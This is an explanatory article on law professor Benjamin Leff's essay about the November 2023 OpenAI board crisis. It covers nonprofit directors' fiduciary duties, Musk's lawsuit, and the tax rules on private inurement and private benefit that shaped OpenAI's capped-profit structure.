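# Benjamin Leff on the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis and the duties of nonprofit directors

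## Who is Benjamin Leff, and what happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

Benjamin Leff is a professor at American University's Washington College of Law, where he teaches federal income tax and the law of nonprofit organizations. In 2024 he published a short essay about OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. A charity controlled OpenAI's business at the time, and in November 2023 the charity's board had fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then taken him back within five days. Leff used the episode to examine an old question in his field, whether a charity can hold a business to a public purpose once the business has taken billions of dollars from investors who expect a return.

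In *Introducing myself*, a post for a tax law blog, Leff (2016) traced his interest in nonprofits to the student cooperatives at Oberlin College, where he studied in the late 1980s. He then did graduate work in American religious history at the University of Chicago before attending Yale Law School. From 2001 to 2007 he practised law in Austin, Texas, where his clients included tax-exempt organizations. He joined American University in 2009.

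Much of Leff's writing has little to do with OpenAI. His curriculum vitae on file at American University lists articles on the taxation of marijuana dealers, the ban on campaigning by charities, and basic income, but it also lists work on more closely related subjects. In 2011 he wrote about federal regulation of the independence of nonprofit boards, and in 2012 he published *The Case Against For-Profit Charity*. In 2015 he wrote about private inurement (the tax term for an excessive benefit that a charity gives to an insider) in social enterprises, which are businesses with a public aim. In February 2020 he spoke on a nonprofit's proposed sale of the .org internet registry to a private investment firm. The curriculum vitae lists no article or lecture on OpenAI.

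### The essay and the lawsuit behind it

The essay appeared in ProMarket, an online magazine based at the University of Chicago's business school. It doesn't show the day it was published. ProMarket's list of articles, *Musk-OpenAI Lawsuit*, places it directly after an article dated 25 March 2024, so it came out on that day or later.

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and, by his own account, gave it tens of millions of dollars. In February 2024 he sued Sam Altman and several OpenAI entities in California, asking the court to stop them from using the charity's assets for their own private gain or that of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. In his complaint, he described the events of November 2023 as a "Board coup" that had wrecked the checks and balances meant to protect OpenAI's mission.

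In *Musk's Lawsuit Ponders if Nonprofit Governance Can Protect a Social Mission*, Leff (2024) expected the state-law claims to fail. Musk eventually lost, as Tufts Now recounts in *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026). Leff was more interested in whether nonprofit law is strong enough to make founders' promises to donors believable. Founders who want to do good with a business need some way to promise donors that it will not end up enriching the people who run it.

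Leff thinks the best available arrangement gives the last word to directors who have no financial stake in the outcome and a duty to pursue the social mission. He also thinks existing law is right to set strict rules for insiders who profit from a charity while giving independent directors wide deference in deciding how to pursue its purpose. He was not sure that the current regime had "any obvious failing", though he allowed that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) or a state attorney general might reasonably look into whether insiders had gained too much.

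Leff admits that the events of November 2023 only partly fit this view. He treats the firing as the clearest evidence that the structure was legally sound, because a board without power over the business could not have done it. The rehiring, he writes, "calls into question" whether the same structure could protect the mission. How much weight to give the rehiring against the firing depends a good deal on what happened and in what order.

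### A charity in charge of a business

Musk, Altman and others set up OpenAI, Inc. (the OpenAI nonprofit) in 2015 as a charity that would develop AI for the public benefit. It raised $130 million in donations, by Leff's figure, but its leaders decided that the mission needed far more than donors would give. In 2019 they created a for-profit business beneath the charity, called the capped-profit company because it limited investors' returns. Microsoft became its main backer. Fortune (2023) put Microsoft's investment at $13 billion, while *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), a Financial Times report carried in The Irish Times, described a pledge of up to that sum. The charity's board kept control throughout. According to Leff, the founders did not set up an ordinary company because neither Musk nor Altman, at least in their public statements, trusted profit-seeking companies,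 including their own, to develop AI safely. In ProMarket's *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose?* (2024), the law professor Roberto Tallarita observed that the leading AI laboratories had all adopted unusual structures to shield a social purpose from the pressure to maximize profit.

### The vote of 17 November

At the start of November 2023, the OpenAI nonprofit had six directors. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director without warning. Three more directors had left earlier in the year, which reduced the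 number of votes needed for a majority to four. With Altman and Brockman excluded from the discussion, removing Altman required the votes of Sutskever and all three outsiders.

They had those four votes on Friday, 17 November. The announcement by OpenAI (2023) gave one reason, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and said this had hindered the board in doing its job. It did not accuse him of financial wrongdoing or name any incident. Fuller accounts came later, some in testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's suit. The board made the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. It also removed Brockman as chair. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), he had not known what his colleagues were planning. The announcement said he would stay on as an employee, but he resigned in protest.

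The same announcement described a majority of the board as independent and said that the independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. They were a majority after the vote, when D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner made up three of the four remaining directors, but before it they had been three of six.

Microsoft had almost no warning of the firing. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of it one minute before the public did, according to an Axios report that Fortune relayed. Singh (2023), in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella, the biggest OpenAI investor, was blindsided*, gave the interval as 20 minutes. Either way, Microsoft had no real chance to argue. Leff writes that the board acted over Microsoft's "obvious objection", which fairly describes where Microsoft's interests lay, but Microsoft objected only afterwards.

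### The job offer and the employees' letter

Over the weekend, Altman reappeared at OpenAI's headquarters while investors and senior staff pressed for his return. On Sunday night the directors turned him down and appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch, to replace Murati as interim chief executive. Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, which Robison (2023) reported before 4 a.m. New York time on Monday. Microsoft also committed to hiring any other OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

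The offer meant that employees could credibly threaten to leave for Microsoft. On Monday, 20 November, staff sent the directors a letter, and Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduced its demands. The staff wanted all current directors to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd", and then resign. They also wanted Altman and Brockman reinstated. Taylor had been co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Hurd, a former congressman, was one of three directors who had left the board earlier in 2023. The signatories said that if the board refused, they might leave for Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for them all. They also alleged that the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission."

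About 500 people signed at first, and Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) reported that the count had passed 700 by the afternoon. The Financial Times reported that 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed by the end of the day. The number shows how little support the directors had inside the company. It is weaker evidence of what the staff thought about the mission, because signing carried little risk once Microsoft had promised jobs, and a pending share sale at a valuation of $86 billion also depended on the outcome.

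Sutskever, who had voted for the firing three days earlier, also signed and apologized for his part in it. His vote alone could not reverse the decision, because the three outside directors still formed a majority of the four-member board. They held out through Monday. A person with direct knowledge of the talks told the Financial Times that they were ready to find out whether the employees would quit. Meanwhile, venture capital investors were exploring legal action to force the board to act. Nadella said Microsoft would benefit whether Altman worked there or at OpenAI, The Irish Times reported.

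### Who left and who stayed

The directors gave way on Tuesday, 21 November, and agreed to rehire Altman and Brockman. Nadella (2023) welcomed the changes to the board in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella*, calling them a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance". Fortune (2023) reported that Altman was formally reinstated on 29 November, when he and the new chairman, Taylor, wrote to the staff. Their messages, published as *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, named Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo as directors. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. Altman added that OpenAI had not lost a single employee.

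| Date | Directors of the OpenAI nonprofit |
|---|---|
| Before 17 November 2023 | Brockman (chair), Altman, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After the vote of 17 November | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner |
| After Altman's return | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo |
| From 8 March 2024 | Taylor (chair), Summers, D'Angelo, Altman, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman, Fidji Simo |

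The settlement was a compromise, though a lopsided one, and Leff overstates the independent directors' defeat when he writes that they reversed themselves within days, took Altman back "and then resigned". McCauley and Toner left, but D'Angelo, who had also voted for the firing, kept his seat, even though the employees had demanded that every director go. Altman and Brockman had both sat on the board before the crisis, and neither got his seat back in November.

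### The WilmerHale review

The new board had promised an independent review. Taylor and Summers formed the committee that oversaw it, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale, whose lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced the result and said that Altman would rejoin the board. Three new directors would also join: Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Simo, the chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The board also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created a whistleblower hotline and a committee on mission and strategy.

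OpenAI published a summary of the findings but kept the report private. The public therefore depends on the account of a two-member committee, and both members had joined the board in the settlement that brought Altman back. Even so, the summary does not fully vindicate him. WilmerHale traced the firing to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, and concluded that the board's statement of 17 November had accurately given its reasons. It found that the decision had not come from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors and customers. That finding weakens a common interpretation of the crisis, that a charity's board stepped in to stop a dangerous technology, though a board that cannot trust its chief executive's word will also struggle to judge whether the work is safe.

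WilmerHale was more critical of how the directors removed Altman. It found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which described "a deliberative review process". The directors had believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the whole company. Taylor told reporters that the review had also found that the board "acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024), but the published summary does not contain that phrase.

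WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it dismissed Altman, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal." Press accounts tended to focus on the second conclusion. Together, the two conclusions mean that the directors were free to either fire Altman or keep him.

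## To whom did OpenAI's directors owe their duties?

WilmerHale concluded that the directors were free to fire Altman or keep him. This fits the wide deference that Leff would give disinterested directors in how they pursue a charity's mission. His essay doesn't use the term "fiduciary duty", the legal duty of a person who manages something for others to act with care and loyalty to the interest served. He also doesn't discuss what OpenAI's directors owed its employees. The OpenAI nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so most of the answers about its directors' duties come from Delaware law.

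### What Delaware law asks of a charity's directors

Directors of a Delaware corporation have two main duties, as lawyers at Foley & Lardner explained in an article on the crisis. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves reasonably before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the corporation's interests ahead of their own. Nonprofit lawyers often add a duty of obedience, which requires directors to keep the organization to its stated purpose. Delaware's judges have reached much the same result without using that term.

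They did so in the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). Fred Kirby II ran a charitable foundation that his grandfather had set up in 1931. In 1984 he secretly made his wife and four children members of the foundation, which gave them the power to elect its directors, and two years later they voted his three siblings off the board. The siblings sued. Delaware's attorney general joined them and also challenged a 1985 deal in which the foundation had swapped its shares in Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired, for American Express stock.

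The attorney general wanted the court to judge the swap by the law of trusts, which almost entirely forbids trustees to do business with themselves. The court refused, reasoning that a founder who sets up a corporation has chosen the more flexible rules of corporate law, and that judges should respect that choice. Under those rules, independent directors can approve a deal in which their colleagues have a stake. But all four of the foundation's directors owned Alleghany stock, so none was independent. They therefore had to meet a strict test of fairness, and the court found that they had.

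The judges deferred more to directors who had no personal interest in a decision. They would not "second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by the people in charge of a charity, but they held that those people have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals, or that jeopardizes the assets, is outside the corporation's legal powers. Fred had deceived his siblings, but he owed his duties only to the foundation, which he had not harmed.

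The directors who fired Altman appear to have met this standard. Foley & Lardner's lawyers knew of no report that any of them stood to gain at the corporation's expense. The lawyers were less sure about the duty of care. The surprise firing, the exclusion of Brockman and the apparent disregard for the employees' pending share sale made them doubt that the board had studied the relevant information closely enough. The nonprofit law scholars Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz were more sympathetic in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. The directors seemed worried that they could no longer supervise Altman well enough to tell whether he was advancing the charity's purposes. If so, the scholars argued, the directors were doing their duty when they removed him.

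### The purpose clause and the operating agreement

The special duty in *Oberly* depends on what a particular charity is for. In 2015, OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, its founding document, committed it to research, develop and distribute AI technology that would "benefit the public". Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz quoted that version, but OpenAI had amended the certificate in April 2020. The amendment changed the purpose to ensuring "that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The amended text appears in Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from law professors, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that works largely on its own and outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The amended purpose was in force in November 2023, and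 it applies to AGI no matter who builds it.

OpenAI's leaders had described the directors' duties in similar terms. OpenAI's 2018 charter said "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. In May 2023, six months before the board fired him, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that each director had to act to further the mission. He said the nonprofit's principal beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors."

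An operating agreement is the contract that governs a limited liability company and its investors. The capped-profit company's agreement put the company's duty to the mission and the charter before "any obligation to generate a profit". The company might never make a profit, and OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" because it was hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed. When OpenAI created the business in 2019, it announced that both investors and employees signed agreements putting the charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake."

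In a May 2025 follow-up to Not for Private Gain (2025), some of the same signatories explained that the contract changed the duties that would otherwise have applied inside the company so that they matched the nonprofit's. The nonprofit's directors could therefore run the business without owing its investors a competing duty to make money. The signatories noted that the full agreement was not public, so outsiders have had to rely on the passages OpenAI chose to publish.

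### Could the directors let the company be destroyed?

According to the employees' letter, the directors said that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. The letter is hostile to the directors and gives little context, but the reported remark still raises the question of whether a board may legally put the interests of "all of humanity" first to the exclusion of investors and employees. Lawyers at Foley & Lardner asked that question and wrote that they had "doubts."

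Those doubts are hard to reconcile with the documents. Investors and employees had agreed in writing that their interests came second to the mission. The amended purpose can be met without OpenAI's survival, and the promise to help a rival project makes sense only if OpenAI could sometimes serve its mission by ceasing to compete. Brockman himself said in 2019 that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". The directors' remark was right as a statement about the charity's purpose.

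Even so, *Oberly* requires directors to protect a charity's assets as well as its goals, and control of a business worth tens of billions of dollars was surely the OpenAI nonprofit's most valuable asset. The directors therefore could not have let the company fall apart without some reason to think that the mission would go better without it. Such a reason was hard to find that November, because most of the staff were threatening to carry on the same work at Microsoft, where no charity's board would have been in charge. The directors would have had to make a judgment about this, but a court would probably not have examined it closely if they had made it honestly and with nothing to gain.

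Investors and employees therefore mattered as means to the mission. OpenAI could not develop advanced AI without capital and researchers, so a board that ignored investors and employees might well have been neglecting its duty. According to the signatories of the April 2025 letter, directors may consider these groups' interests when doing so advances the charitable purpose, but never at its expense. OpenAI had complained about roughly this limit in December 2024, when it argued for a new structure, saying the existing one did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission."

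Foley & Lardner's lawyers came closer to treating financial success as a good in itself. They asked whether the money Altman brought in, including more than $1.6 billion in annualized revenue, should have outweighed whatever harm the directors thought he was doing to the mission. The lawyers wrote that, judging by his quick return, the answer seemed to be "a resounding yes". But his return shows only that investors and employees had bargaining power, not that they had a legal claim on the board.

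### Is humanity too vague a beneficiary?

Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, objects that a duty to humanity is so broad that it is hard to see how it can "constrain, discipline, or bind at all". He compares this duty with the one in *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case about two men who had invested together in the lease of a building. Near the end of the lease, the landlord offered one of them a more valuable deal, and he took it without telling the other. The court held that he should have disclosed the offer and let his partner share in it. A judge could name the person wronged and what he had lost, but it is much harder to say what OpenAI's directors owed humanity in November 2023. They could have defended both the firing and the rehiring four days later as good for humanity.

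In a ProMarket article that he shared with Dana Brakman Reiser of Brooklyn Law School, the law professor Anupam Chander found the founding documents similarly loose. Altman could argue, for instance, that free access to ChatGPT itself benefited the public.

Most charities serve people whom nobody could list by name, so the law makes directors answerable to the organization. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that the duties "run to the nonprofit entity in light of its charitable purposes". Even a broad purpose excludes some things. Not for Private Gain argued that grants for health care and education, however worthwhile, would not fulfil OpenAI's purpose. It gave the hypothetical example of a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to pay for other good works. Courts can also apply the ban on private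 gain with some precision, as the judges in *Oberly* did when they compared the price of the stock swap with what the foundation could have got elsewhere.

None of this helps much when directors must choose between two plausible ways of serving the mission, and Latsonas has a point about those cases. But they don't undermine Leff's defence of the law, because he relies on directors having no money at stake, not on courts checking their choices. The drawback is that when the purpose is vague, a great deal depends on who the directors are.

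### Who can enforce the duty

During the crisis, Godoy (2023) asked legal experts who could overrule the board (*Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes*). Alexander Reid, a lawyer who advises nonprofits, told her that only judges or state attorneys general could force the directors out. Attorneys general often don't need to sue, he said, because "their mere presence typically gets results". In 2016, for example, the trust that controls Hershey agreed to replace some of its board members after Pennsylvania's attorney general challenged its spending.

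Directors can also sue one another for failing in their duties. Godoy noted that this made Sutskever perhaps the only person outside government who could formally challenge the firing, and by then he regretted his vote. The IRS can penalize charities that break federal tax law, but Darryll Jones, a law professor at Florida A&M University, told her that many scholars find enforcement against nonprofits severely lacking.

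Donors usually have no right to sue. As Brakman Reiser explains, a gift stops being the donor's property once the charity has it, and the donor can go to court over its use only if the terms of the gift allow it. Even those terms don't let a donor challenge how the charity pursues its overall mission. She argues that the rule protects charities, whose missions are often divisive. If any donor or member of the public could sue, opponents could use up a charity's money with nuisance suits, competitors could use the courts to extract its assets, and fewer good people would agree to serve as directors. The concern about competitors was relevant in Musk's case because he had launched a rival company, xAI, in 2023.

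Brakman Reiser thought Musk "surely the wrong person" to bring the claim, but she feared that nobody else would. Attorneys general have small budgets, and a case against OpenAI's leaders could anger several technology billionaires. Delaware's attorney general had raised a similar problem in *Oberly*, arguing that it was unfair to make a charity's beneficiaries depend on "the inclination and budget of a public official", but the court replied that protecting the beneficiaries was his job.

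Officials eventually used their power in OpenAI's case. The advocacy group Public Citizen had asked California's attorney general to investigate whether the for-profit business had taken effective control of the charity. It cited a state law that lets him seek to dissolve a nonprofit that fails to carry out its purposes. Instead of seeking dissolution, he signed an agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 that set conditions under which he would not oppose its restructuring (California Attorney General, 2025). A negotiated settlement can bind a charity without the public reasoning that a court would have to give. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies mission-driven organizations at Tufts University, told Tufts Now that the public deserves to see why the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the change.

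### Musk's complaint about open source

Musk believed that OpenAI's mission required it to keep its technology open source, meaning free for others to inspect and use. Leff answers that if Musk did not want independent directors to decide this, the founding documents should have clearly restricted their choice. Without such a restriction, Musk and the directors only disagreed about how best to pursue the mission, and Leff thinks the law is right to side with the directors.

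The 2015 certificate said the corporation would "seek to open source technology" for the public "when applicable", wording that Leff doesn't discuss. Chander called this a loose commitment, and thought it plausible that OpenAI had kept its most advanced work private partly to keep it out of the wrong hands. The clause supports Leff's position more than Musk's, because deciding when open source is applicable is a job for the corporation's directors.

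*Oberly* also supports Leff. The Kirby siblings had relied on a 1966 letter in which their father hoped that later generations of the family would take an interest in managing the foundation. The court gave the letter no legal weight because the father could have written his wish into the corporate documents but had not. But it said such a letter might help a judge interpret an ambiguous certificate, so Musk could have argued that "when applicable" was ambiguous and offered the founders' emails to explain it. After the trial, Monica Llorente, a specialist in corporate structure, told Northwestern that new companies will have to settle the terms with their funders clearly at the start.

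### The verdict of May 2026

Musk's state suit of February 2024 included claims for breach of contract and breach of fiduciary duty. He filed a new case in federal court on 5 August 2024, and the claims that reached a jury in Oakland in 2026 were for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment over the $38 million he had given OpenAI. If those gifts had created a trust with binding terms, Musk might avoid the usual bar on suits by donors. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for the OpenAI defendants, replied that he had given the money without conditions and so had no trust to enforce (Michigan Public, 2026). Her argument resembles the reasoning in *Oberly*, where the court described a gift to a charitable corporation as made "outright" for its corporate purposes.

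Much depended on the answer, because Musk wanted the defendants to give OpenAI's charity up to $150 billion, and he wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business.

The jury decided the case on timing. Musk had three years to sue, and because the two sides disagreed about the facts, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice declined to reject his claims as late (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk said that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profits. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that the for-profit business dated from 2019. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, the nine jurors sided with OpenAI, finding that Musk had known about the conduct before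 the cut-off date of 5 August 2021 (Swift and Miller, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims as "untimely" (Fortune, 2026).

Timing was the first question on the verdict form, so the jurors never decided whether anyone had breached a charitable trust. Nor did they decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach, or whether Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's staff should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, told reporters that the decision was "a substantive one" and presented it as support for OpenAI's claim to be a mission-driven nonprofit. But a finding about what Musk knew in 2021 can't support that claim. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals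 court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

Even a verdict for Musk would have settled little about the directors' duties in November 2023, because his claims did not require the jury to decide whether the directors had done their duty when they fired Altman or when they rehired him. Musk's lawyers presented hours of testimony about both decisions, but they used it to cast doubt on Altman's integrity and commitment to the mission.

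## What power did the board have over the capped-profit company, and why did tax law require it?

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit could fire the head of a business worth more than $80 billion because their charity controlled every company in the group, even though outside investors had supplied most of the money. According to Leff, OpenAI's lawyers gave the charity so much power because of federal tax law.

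### From the board to the business

The nonprofit exercised control through OpenAI GP LLC, a small company it wholly owned. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz wrote on the CLS Blue Sky Blog that this company had two roles. First, it was the general partner of OpenAI LP, a limited partnership in which employees and outside investors held stakes. In a limited partnership, the general partner runs the business and the other partners mostly put in money. Second, it was the manager of OpenAI LLC, the operating company. OpenAI LP owned most of OpenAI LLC, and Microsoft owned a minority.

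A majority of the nonprofit's directors could therefore decide who ran the business, regardless of the nonprofit's stake in the partnership or share of the profits. The three scholars did not know how large that stake was.

Chan Loui (2024), in *OpenAI's structure raises questions about protecting its charitable mission*, put Microsoft's interest in the operating company's profits at 40 percent. The profits Microsoft could receive were capped, and its interest gave it no seat on the nonprofit's board and no vote on who should be chief executive. Microsoft's commercial agreements covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. Chan Loui pointed out that OpenAI had a reason to delay announcing AGI because so much of Microsoft's money was at stake.

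### The cap on returns

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to the nonprofit. If one of them put in $10 million and its stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million.

Chan Loui wondered whether such a high limit was a cap at all. Very few companies ever return 100 times an investment. Even the share price of Nvidia, the chipmaker that had profited most visibly from the AI boom, had risen only about 30-fold in five years. If the 100-fold limit applied to Microsoft's investment of more than $10 billion, Microsoft could collect more than $1 trillion before reaching it, though later investors may have had lower caps. The board's control mattered from the start, but the cap would have mattered only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history.

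### Two rules with similar names

A charity may raise money from investors who want a profit. But two tax law rules, on private inurement and private benefit, limit what the charity can give them. Leff writes that anyone who confuses the two rules can't understand what nonprofit law does and doesn't do.

The tax code bans private inurement, or excessive benefits to insiders. It forbids any part of a charity's net earnings from going to "any private shareholder or individual", which courts take to mean people with influence over the charity. Inurement therefore requires both an insider, whom tax lawyers call a disqualified person, and a benefit worth more than what the insider gave in return. A charity can pay its chief executive a salary or borrow from a director, as long as the salary isn't excessive and the interest rate isn't above the market rate.

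Any amount of inurement can cost a charity its tax exemption. Until 1996 the IRS had no lesser penalty for most charities, but Congress then added taxes on the people involved. According to *Taxes on Excess Benefit Transactions*, a chapter of the IRS's staff manual, the insider owes 25 percent of the excess benefit, and a further 200 percent if he doesn't correct the transaction in time. Managers who knowingly approved it owe 10 percent, up to a combined $20,000 per transaction. Leff's essay says the charity, too, can face "very significant penalties", but these taxes fall only on the insider and the managers, while the charity risks losing its exemption.

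Private benefit is an excessive benefit that a charity gives to someone who is not an insider. This rule comes from a Treasury regulation under which a charity must serve "a public rather than a private interest". A small private benefit does no harm if it is a by-product of charitable work, so the IRS can act only when the benefit is substantial. Its one sanction is to revoke the exemption. (Leff's essay calls this "dissolution", but a nonprofit can survive without its exemption.)

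### Why the law is stricter with insiders

Leff (2015), in *Preventing Private Inurement in Tranched Social Enterprises*, explained the difference with a hypothetical business that replaces charcoal stoves in Mozambique with cleaner ethanol ones. The business is "tranched", meaning it has layers of investors on different terms. Ordinary investors get paid first, while a charity accepts a lower or riskier return so that poor families can afford the stoves. OpenAI's structure was similar because the nonprofit would receive what was left after investors had reached their caps.

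The danger is that the charity's money will raise the investors' profits instead of lowering the price of stoves. This is hard to detect because a fair return depends on how risky the investment was, and even professional appraisers can't measure that exactly. Donors in another country will also struggle to learn whether the stoves are any good.

Leff's solution draws on the work of the legal scholar Henry Hansmann. Because a charity's results are hard to check, the law focuses on whether the people in charge can enrich themselves. An insider can divert a charity's money to himself, but an outsider must first persuade directors who gain nothing by giving it away. Leff concedes that having such directors lowers the risk without removing it, and he leaves open "how much work 'independence' can do."

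Leff's 2015 proposals were stricter than the existing law, which he later defended in ProMarket. Under that law, Altman could invest if he received no more than an outsider would. In 2015, Leff wanted to bar a charity's insiders from investing on better terms than the charity when it accepted worse terms than other investors to support a business. His rule would be easier to enforce at a company like OpenAI, because it is hard to say what a fair return was on a 2019 stake in an unproven AI laboratory. But it would have stopped OpenAI from using equity to recruit senior executives whose jobs made them insiders of the nonprofit.

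### What hospitals had to do with it

The private benefit rule is vague, and in the 1990s this became a problem for charitable hospitals. Many were short of capital and under pressure from managed care, and some put their entire operations into joint ventures with for-profit chains. The IRS had to decide whether a hospital that did this still qualified as a charity.

In *Rev. Rul. 98-15* (1998), the IRS compared two hypothetical hospital ventures, each between a charity and a for-profit partner. In the first, the charity kept its tax exemption. It chose three of the five board members, the venture's governing documents put the community's health ahead of profit, and an unrelated company managed the hospital. In the second, the charity lost its exemption. The charity and its partner each chose three of the six board members, and the documents did not require the venture to put charity first.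 A subsidiary of the for-profit partner managed the hospital and could renew its own contract, and the top two executives had previously worked for the partner.

The courts took a similar approach. In *Redlands Surgical Services v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, a charity's only activity was its partnership with a for-profit company, and the partnership had an interest in a surgery centre. Davis Wright Tremaine's *IRS Wins Redlands Case* (1999) reported that the charity had 46 percent of the partnership's profits and half the seats on its board. The United States Tax Court ruled in 1999 that the charity had "ceded effective control" to private parties and so did not qualify for exemption. A federal appeals court agreed in 2001.

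St. David's, a charitable hospital system in Austin, did better. In 1996 it formed a partnership with the hospital chain HCA. HCA appointed half of the board, and its subsidiary ran the hospitals. St. David's argued that the partnership's charitable work should decide the case, and it pointed to emergency rooms that treated people who couldn't pay. In *St. David's Health Care System v. United States of America* (2003), the Fifth Circuit replied that control was the main issue. Courts presume that a venture serves profit if for-profit partners have "either formal or effective control", and that it serves charity if the charity keeps control. The court also noted that St. David's had needed the deal more than HCA had, which might have led it to concede too much.

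The appeals court sent the case back for trial, and in March 2004 a jury found that St. David's had kept enough control to remain exempt. Health Law Blog's *U.S. won't appeal jury verdict in St. David's case* (2004) reported that the government had decided not to appeal and that nearly $40 million in taxes, interest and penalties had been at stake. Redlands and St. David's each had half the board seats but got different results, so a charity with an evenly split board can't be sure how a court will rule.

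Leff infers that OpenAI's lawyers put independent directors "unambiguously" in control to avoid that uncertainty. He cites no statement from the lawyers, but the inference is plausible because the operating agreement's clause putting the mission before profit closely resembles one in the hospital venture that the ruling approved. OpenAI also needed a strong case for exemption because it did almost all its work through the business. In a 2015 article, Leff argued that the IRS should not insist on formal control when a venture is only a small part of what a charity does, but that exception would not have helped OpenAI. Tax law was probably not the only reason for the structure, since the founders also professed distrust of profit-seeking companies.

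### Three invented cases

Suppose a charity controls an AI company that sells shares to outside investors for $100 each. The charity's chief executive buys 100,000 shares at $40, paying $4 million for shares worth $10 million. Unless the $6 million discount was reasonable pay for his work, it is private inurement. The IRS counts benefits that a charity provides through businesses it controls, so the discount counts even though the shares came from the company. He would owe $1.5 million in tax, plus another $12 million if he didn't correct the deal in time. Directors who knowingly approved it would owe at most $20,000 between them, which is a weak deterrent in a company of this size.

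Suppose an outside fund invests $100 million and receives a stake worth $130 million. The fund has no influence over the charity, so there is no inurement and nobody owes the special taxes. The IRS could still ask whether the extra $30 million is a private benefit. If independent directors control the company and honestly thought they needed the money for the mission, Leff would defer to them. In his 2015 article, he acknowledged a stricter view, which the appeals judge Richard Posner had suggested in an earlier case. Under that view, a charity that carelessly overpays an outsider might also break the rule. Leff opposed it because it would make investors nervous about any deal that turned out well.

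In the third case, the investor pays a fair price but gets a veto over hiring and firing the chief executive. In the hospital venture that the IRS approved, the charity's three board members could choose key executives alone. In the one it rejected, they needed at least one vote from the partner's side. A veto would move a charity closer to the rejected arrangement, although the IRS weighed several facts together and did not say that this one would be decisive. A veto might also give the investor enough influence to count as an insider, in which case any excessive return would be inurement. If Microsoft had held such a veto in November 2023, the directors could not have fired Altman without its consent.

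### Was Microsoft an insider?

Leff writes that Microsoft was not a disqualified person because it did not formally control the venture, and that its profits therefore "cannot be inurement." But section 4958 of the tax code, which imposes the special taxes, does not require control. It covers anyone who was "in a position to exercise substantial influence" over the charity at any time in the previous five years.

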